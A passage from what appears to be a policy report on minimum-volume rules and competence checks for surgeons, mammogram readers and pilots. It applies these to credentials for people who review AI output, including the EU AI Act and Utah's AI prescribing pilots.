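Any minimum excludes some people who do good work. Suppose that low-volume surgeons have an average patient death rate of 6%, that their true rates vary with a standard deviation of two percentage points, and that high-volume surgeons average 4%. A minimum would then exclude every low-volume surgeon, including the roughly 16 in every 100 who are safer than the average high-volume surgeon.

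A record of 20 operations is too short to reliably distinguish a safer surgeon from a less safe one. A surgeon with a true patient death rate of 4% has a 44% chance of completing 20 operations without a death, and one with a rate of 6% has a 29% chance. Setting the minimum volume at the level where the benefit is clearest can exclude nearly all surgeons. Farjah and colleagues found that only 8% of lung surgeons operated often enough for their volume to be associated with better results.

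The effect of a minimum also depends on what an excluded surgeon would otherwise have done. *Comparison of Mortality Risk With Different Surgeon and Hospital Operative Volumes* argues that the research behind American minimums rests on simplistic comparisons of busy surgeons with less busy ones. Such a comparison may help a patient choose a surgeon, but it doesn't predict what will happen if a hospital makes a surgeon who does six pancreatic operations a year do ten, because the busy surgeons may have been better to begin with. Yet a surgeon might increase from six to ten in response to the Leapfrog Group (2026), which recommends that hospitals require ten a year before they let a surgeon do the operation.

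### Reviews of hospital privileges

American hospitals grant each doctor privileges, or permission to do particular procedures there. In 2008 the Joint Commission, which accredits most of the country's hospitals, began to require two kinds of review. Doctors who are new to a hospital or want to add a procedure get a focused evaluation, in which colleagues watch some of their first cases or review the records afterwards. The hospital decides how many cases are enough. A complaint or a run of bad results can also lead to a focused evaluation. Everyone else gets an ongoing evaluation, in which each department reviews data on every doctor at least once a year.

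Reviewing each doctor's results is closer to testing performance than any minimum volume is, but one doctor's figures for one period contain little information. Suppose a surgeon does 40 operations between reviews, serious complications normally follow 2% of them, and the department investigates anyone with three or more. It will investigate about 5% of surgeons whose complication rate is normal. If a surgeon's rate has doubled to 4%, the department has only a 21% chance of noticing at the next review.

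Unusually high death rates are even harder to detect for rare operations. *Assessing quality of hepato-pancreato-biliary surgery* calculated how far a hospital's death rate must exceed the national benchmark before it counts as a statistical outlier. For the most common major pancreatic operation, which has a benchmark death rate of 2.7%, a hospital with 20 patients a year would count as an outlier only if its rate were more than 18 percentage points above the benchmark. An individual surgeon at that hospital would have even fewer patients.

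Focused evaluations partly avoid this problem because an observer can judge how well a surgeon performs the dozens of steps in a single operation, not just whether the patient recovered. But the observer may be lenient and sees only a few cases, which a poor surgeon can get through by luck.

### Minimum numbers of mammograms

American law requires a doctor who interprets mammograms to have read at least 960 in the previous 24 months. The British screening programme expects 5,000 a year, about ten times the American rate. At the detection rate in English screening, roughly eight cancers per 1,000 women, a doctor reading the minimum number would see about four cancers a year under the American rule and about 39 under the British one.

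Enforcing a minimum removes the readers below it from the data, so it is hard to tell whether readers above it do better. The studies of British readers described earlier compared only readers who had met the requirement. Scott and Gale's finding that weekly volume made no significant difference therefore suggests that reading more than the British minimum adds little. It leaves open whether someone who reads 480 films a year misses more cancers than someone who reads 5,000.

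The American rule is more useful as a model of what to do when a reader falls short. Readers who drop below 960 films in two years may not read alone until they have read 240 more under direct supervision, or enough to bring their two-year total back to 960 if that takes fewer. The supervisor may notice lost skill, but the rule doesn't set a score that the reader must reach. Britain requires readers to take the PERFORMS test sets as well as meet a minimum count, so a reader who meets the count can still be flagged for missing cancers.

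### The 1,500-hour rule for airline pilots

In February 2009 a Colgan Air regional airliner crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing 50 people. Congress responded in 2010 with a law that raised the experience required of airline first officers, who could previously start with a commercial licence and about 250 flight hours. Since the summer of 2013 most have needed 1,500 hours, though former military pilots need 750 and graduates of approved aviation degrees need 1,000 or 1,250.

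The crash is a poor argument for this particular rule, because both Colgan pilots had flown well over 1,500 hours. Investigators blamed the captain for responding to a stall warning by pulling the nose up when he should have lowered it. He had also failed several earlier flight tests, which the new minimum would not have taken into account.

Pilot unions and families of the victims credit the rule with making flying safer. Regional airlines say it has made pilots scarce and that many of the extra hours, often spent teaching beginners in small aircraft, do little to prepare someone for an airliner. The accident record cannot settle the dispute, because no airline covered by the rule had another fatal passenger crash between the Colgan accident and the summer of 2013, and the number could not fall below zero. Congress also ordered new rules on fatigue and better training in stall recovery,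 so it would be hard to isolate the effect of flight hours even if crashes were common.

Knecht's research on private pilots offers little support for the 1,500-hour figure either, because its estimates become unreliable well before that point and concern a very different kind of flying.

### Recent flying and simulator checks

Separate American rules deal with skills that fade. A pilot may carry passengers only after making three take-offs and three landings in the previous 90 days. To fly by instruments, a pilot must have practised six approaches, along with holding patterns and navigation, in the previous six months. A pilot who hasn't done so has another six months to catch up in practice conditions, and after that must pass a proficiency check with an instructor or examiner.

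Pilots who miss the deadline therefore lose their permission automatically, and no one has to prove that they have got worse. At first they can regain it by practising. After a longer gap, when practice alone may not be enough, they have to demonstrate the skill.

Under the standard rules, airline captains also take a proficiency check at least once a year, usually in a simulator, with further simulator training or another check in between. The examiner can simulate an engine failure just after take-off, which most captains will never face in an airliner. This serves the same purpose as a planted case, although captains know the test is coming and can prepare for it.

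### What a count can and cannot do

Critics of the Volume Pledge wanted hospitals to publish death rates instead of relying on operation counts, but Pronovost argues that a hospital that does one or two of an operation each year would need decades to produce a precise rate. A count is available immediately, costs almost nothing, and can be used to stop someone from working before a patient comes to harm. It is also hard to dispute. The German hospitals that went to court over knee replacements disputed the threshold, not the number of operations they had done.

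The objection to minimum-volume rules is that they measure exposure rather than skill. A surgeon can repeat the same mistake for 50 operations, and an hour of flying in clear weather counts as much as an hour in a storm. A person who reviews AI output can approve 1,000 cases without recognising any of their errors. Tests measure skill directly, but they are expensive and need many cases to be precise. Infrequent or predictable tests may also measure how well people prepare for them.

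A minimum volume can make performance measurable, so counts and tests are less opposed than this suggests. In the pancreatic figures, a hospital performing 20 operations a year can be identified as an outlier only if its excess death rate reaches 18.6 percentage points, but at 100 operations a year the threshold falls to 6.4. Even if the extra practice improved nobody's skill, a hospital with too many deaths would be easier to find.

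## Credentials for people who oversee AI

Mammogram readers in Britain have to read a minimum number of films and take regular test sets. From December 2027, the European Union's AI Act will require "competence" of people who oversee high-risk AI, but it doesn't set a minimum number of cases or require a test. In Utah, a 2026 pilot lets an AI prescribe acne treatments under physician review. The number of reviewed cases determines how much freedom the AI gets, but those cases provide very little information about how well the physicians review.

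### What European law requires

Article 4 of the AI Act originally required organisations that develop AI or use it in their work to make their best effort to ensure that staff had enough "AI literacy", meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, weakened this duty. Organisations must now take measures that support AI literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. According to the amending law, a stricter duty would burden smaller companies.

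The Bundesnetzagentur, a German regulator, confirms in *AI literacy* that Article 4 of the EU AI Act requires no certificate or standard course. It recommends refresher training when systems change, and warns that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of an organisation's duty of care, especially if someone is harmed.

Articles 14 and 26 are stricter, but they cover only high-risk systems, such as AI used in recruitment or in many medical devices. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must design these systems so that overseers can understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness alone is a weak safeguard, since in the experiments with fact-checkers and student pilots, people who had been warned about an AI's errors still followed its wrong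 advice.

When an AI identifies someone remotely, for example from a camera image, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires at least two competent people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it, although national or EU law can waive this for police and border control. If each person catches 60% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, the pair catches 84%. But if half the false matches are hard to spot, and each person catches 25% of those and 95% of the easy ones, the pair catches only 72%, because both people tend to miss the same matches.

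Article 26 requires employers and other organisations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to give them support (European Commission, *Article 26*). These organisations must also keep the system's logs for at least six months. At the Thai radiologists' pace of 31 films a day, six months of logs would cover about 3,900 cases. If the AI is wrong 2% of the time, those cases would include 78 errors, too few to confirm even a fall in the operator's catch rate from 80% to 70%.

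Both articles apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

The delay leaves time to define "competence". The Commission has to publish guidelines on Article 26, and technical standards are also in preparation. Only one, on quality management, had appeared as of October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its author keeps up to date.

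Cars and aircraft have their own safety laws, and Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act don't apply to them directly. Under the 2026 amendments, the authorities that write aviation rules must take the Act's design requirements into account, including Article 14, but not the duty to appoint competent overseers. This gap may matter little for pilots, who already need licences and regular checks, but it matters more for drivers, who don't have to take a new test when a software update changes their car.

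### The Utah prescribing pilots

Utah can temporarily waive some of its rules to let a company test an AI service. In October 2026 it began a year-long pilot with Nolla Health, whose AI prescribes acne treatments to adults without an office visit. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the AI can choose only from approved treatments applied to the skin and doesn't handle severe acne.

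Oversight of the AI's prescribing loosens in three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before it goes out. From the 101st to the 500th patient, the AI prescribes on its own and a physician reviews its decisions daily. (ASCO AI in Oncology's wording could also mean 500 further patients.) After that, a physician checks a sample of decisions each week.

If none of the first 100 prescriptions is wrong, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 3% on the AI's error rate, and 500 clean cases lower the bound to 0.6%. But a case looks clean whenever the physician finds nothing wrong with it. If the physician catches a share c of the AI's errors, the bound becomes

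3 / (n · c)

If a physician who catches 60% of the AI's errors finds none, the upper bound on the AI's error rate is 5% after 100 cases and 1% after 500. If the physician catches only 30% of errors, the bounds are 10% and 2%. A physician who approved everything would also record no errors, but that record would contain no information about the AI.

The first stage is unlikely to pass without a disagreement. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in real cases. At exactly 96%, a physician would disagree about four times in the first 100 cases, and the chance of no disagreements would be 2%. If all four disagreements were AI errors, and the AI made no other errors, the upper bound on its error rate would be about 9%.

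The agreement rate is also hard to interpret, because it mixes the AI's performance with the physician's. With e for the AI's error rate, m for the physician's miss rate and w for the share of correct recommendations that the physician rejects,

agreement = e · m + (1 − e) · (1 − w)

Very different teams can produce the same figure.

| AI error rate | Errors the physician misses | Correct outputs the physician rejects | Agreement | Team failure rate |
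|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 0% | 96% | 1% |
| 20% | 80% | 0% | 96% | 16% |
| 0% | n/a | 4% | 96% | 4% |

In practice, some disagreements will also be differences of opinion between two reasonable treatments.

Utah also relied on agreement rates in an earlier pilot, in which an AI from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. According to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians review the first 250 patients' renewals as they happen and the next 1,000 afterwards. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires monthly reports of how often the AI and a licensed physician agree.

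In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to stop the Doctronic pilot. The state refused, saying that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. Its reply, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026), says that reviewers examine every disagreement between the AI and the physician and assess the risk. These reviews can establish whether the AI or the physician was right, which would distinguish the first team in the table from the third. They would not reveal the second team's problem, because errors the physician misses are recorded as agreements.

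Physicians may also get worse at reviewing as the pilot continues. Suppose that in the third stage of the Nolla pilot, one physician checks 20 prescriptions a week and 2% are wrong. The physician would encounter about 21 errors a year. Even if someone knew about all 21, an estimated catch rate of 80% would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points.

This may be acceptable for skin creams, where most mistakes do little harm. It would be a poor model for more dangerous drugs unless the state also measured the reviewers' performance, which it could do with planted cases or a blind second review.

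### What a credential would have to specify

The research on practice suggests six elements for a credential that gives good evidence of a person's ability to catch an AI's errors. The table separates the elements supported by evidence from AI-assisted work from those that rest mainly on evidence from other fields.

| Element | What the credential would state | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The task, the AI system and its version | Evidence: an update that moved an AI's errors made teams worse in an online game |
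| Entry test | How many known errors the operator must catch, and how many correct outputs the operator may spoil | Analogy: test sets for mammogram readers |
| Supervised period | When the operator may work alone, and when to return to training | Analogy: charts for trainee surgeons |
| Continuing measurement | How often to plant errors, and what result prompts a response | Analogy: threat images in airport screening |
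| Unaided practice | How much work to do without the AI | Conflicting evidence from colonoscopy, and Bainbridge's argument about unused skills |
| Lapse | Which absences and updates suspend the credential | Analogy for absences (surgeons and pilots), evidence for updates |

The evidence for naming the version is the most direct. The entry test has weaker support, because results on mammogram test sets only loosely predicted what readers missed in practice. None of the research shows that operators with such a credential let fewer errors through than those without one. An organisation could test this by introducing the credential in randomly chosen departments first.

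### An illustration with numbers

In a hypothetical hospital, an AI drafts replies to patients' messages and each operator reviews 100 drafts a day. The AI is wrong in 2% of drafts. The hospital wants operators to catch 80% of the errors and considers 60% unacceptable. These figures and the thresholds that follow are illustrative.

The entry test contains 200 drafts from closed cases, 50 of them wrong. To pass, an operator must catch at least 36 of the 50 errors and spoil no more than three of the 150 correct drafts. Someone who catches 80% of errors and spoils 1% of correct drafts has about an 88% chance of passing both parts. The chance of passing the first part is about 5% for someone who catches 60% of errors and 45% for someone who catches 70%, so the result is unreliable for borderline operators.

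One draft in four is wrong in the test, but only one in 50 is wrong at work, and people miss more errors when errors are rare. The hospital therefore adds a supervised period, in which a qualified colleague also reviews every draft before it reaches a patient. The software plants two errors a day and keeps a running total, adding 0.288 for each catch and subtracting 0.693 for each miss. These scores are calculated as for a CUSUM chart.

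Unlike the total in a CUSUM chart, this one can fall below zero and has two limits. The operator qualifies when it reaches 2.94 and goes back to training when it falls to −2.94. With these limits, an operator who catches 80% of errors has about a 95% chance of qualifying, and one who catches 60% has about a 5% chance. The stronger operator needs about 30 planted errors on average, or 15 working days. Qualifying takes at least 11 catches, so nobody can qualify in the first week.

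After that, the software plants one error a day, and the hospital reviews the results after every 50, which takes ten weeks. The hospital responds if the operator has caught fewer than 36. An operator whose catch rate has dropped to 60% will fall short about 95% of the time, while one who still catches 80% will do so about 6% of the time. Over a year, a good operator has roughly a one-in-four chance of at least one false alarm, so the hospital should first examine the missed cases rather than suspend the operator. A CUSUM chart of the same planted errors would usually detect the drop sooner.

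Each operator also writes ten replies a week without a draft, and a colleague grades some of them to detect any decline in unaided skill. Nobody knows whether ten is the right number.

The credential lapses after 30 days away from the work, and the operator regains it by repeating the supervised period. After six months away, the operator also retakes the entry test. These limits are only reasonable guesses. Surgeons' results got worse after much shorter breaks, but reviewing messages is a different skill.

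AI updates need a separate rule. Before installing a new version, the hospital runs it on old cases with known answers and checks whether it makes different kinds of errors. If many of the errors are of new kinds, every operator repeats the entry test with the new version's errors. Otherwise, operators continue as before. At an error rate of 2%, the hospital needs about 2,500 old cases to collect 50 errors from the new version.

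### Vigilance and changing versions

The drivers who spent a month with partial automation became less attentive as they got used to it. A credential that rewarded hours of use could therefore go to the people who check least. This is a good reason to base the credential on the share of AI errors an operator currently catches, and to let experienced operators lose it. Measuring this will not stop their vigilance from declining, so if operators at the hospital regularly fell below the standard after a year, the hospital would need to change the job, for example by having them write their own reply before seeing the AI's.

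AI versions may change faster than people can qualify to oversee them. If every quarterly update required another 15 days of supervision, operators would spend about a quarter of the working year with a colleague checking all their work. Requalifying only when an update changes where the AI makes errors would reduce this burden, but the developer would have to announce updates and keep the old version available for a few weeks, and some online services may do neither.

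In that case the hospital can still measure its operators as a group. With 50 operators and one planted error each per day, it collects 290 results in six working days, enough to detect a fall in the average catch rate from 80% to 70%. Such a fall would show that an update had made oversight less safe, but not which operators had adapted. If versions changed every few weeks, a personal credential for one version would mean little, and the hospital would do better to certify the people, software and checks together.

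### Blame and gaming

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the system and its maker by putting the blame on the operator. A credential could make operators easier to blame, because a company could argue that the person who approved the output was qualified to catch the error.

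The figures behind the credential are a partial answer. In the illustration, an operator reviews about 22,000 drafts in a year of 220 working days, and 440 of those drafts are wrong. An operator who meets the 80% standard will still miss about 88 of them. A single missed error is not evidence of carelessness, so the credential should state the expected number of misses for employers and courts to take into account. It should also state the daily caseload used in the measurement, because if an employer doubles the workload, the operator is no longer working under the conditions in which they qualified.

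Legal responsibility can also stay with the company. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes Nolla fully responsible for monitoring its service and bars it from using its terms of service to exclude liability for harm caused by the AI's output. This protects patients' claims against the company but doesn't by itself settle what happens to a physician who approved a bad prescription.

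People may also learn to pass the test without getting better at the job. Operators could tell one another which cases are planted, much as the Tesla drivers learned to nudge the steering wheel. Using new cases and random timing makes this harder. The incentive to cheat grows with the penalty, which is another reason to retrain operators first when they do poorly.

Employers also have an incentive to cheat, since planting easy errors makes all their staff look competent. The people who choose the cases should have no stake in the results. In the Nolla pilot, the company's chief medical adviser is one of the physicians who oversee the AI. This makes outside checks more valuable, though it doesn't mean the reviews are lenient. The agreement with Utah provides for auditors approved by the state.

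### Spending the money on the AI instead

At three minutes a draft, the entry test in the illustration takes each operator ten hours, and the supervised period takes about 75 hours of a colleague's time. A year of planted errors adds 11 hours. If the credential raised an operator's catch rate from 60% to 80%, it would prevent about 88 missed errors a year. Halving the AI's error rate from 2% to 1% would prevent the same number even if the operator still caught only 60%, and it would help every operator at once. A hospital with 100 operators would spend about 9,600 hours on the credential in the first year, not counting unaided practice, so a better AI may well cost less.

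But a hospital that doesn't measure its operators can't tell whether they are still worth having. Review reduces failures only if the operator corrects more outputs than they spoil. If both kinds of failure are equally harmful, this requires the AI's error rate to be above

w / (c + w)

where c is the catch rate and w the share of correct outputs that the operator spoils. For an operator who catches 80% of errors and spoils 1% of correct drafts, the break-even point is an AI error rate of about 1.2%. When the AI is wrong 2% of the time, this operator lowers the failure rate to about 1.4%. Once the AI is wrong only 1% of the time, the same operator raises it to about 1.2%, and patients would be safer if the hospital sent the AI's drafts unreviewed, or had the operator review only those most likely to be wrong.
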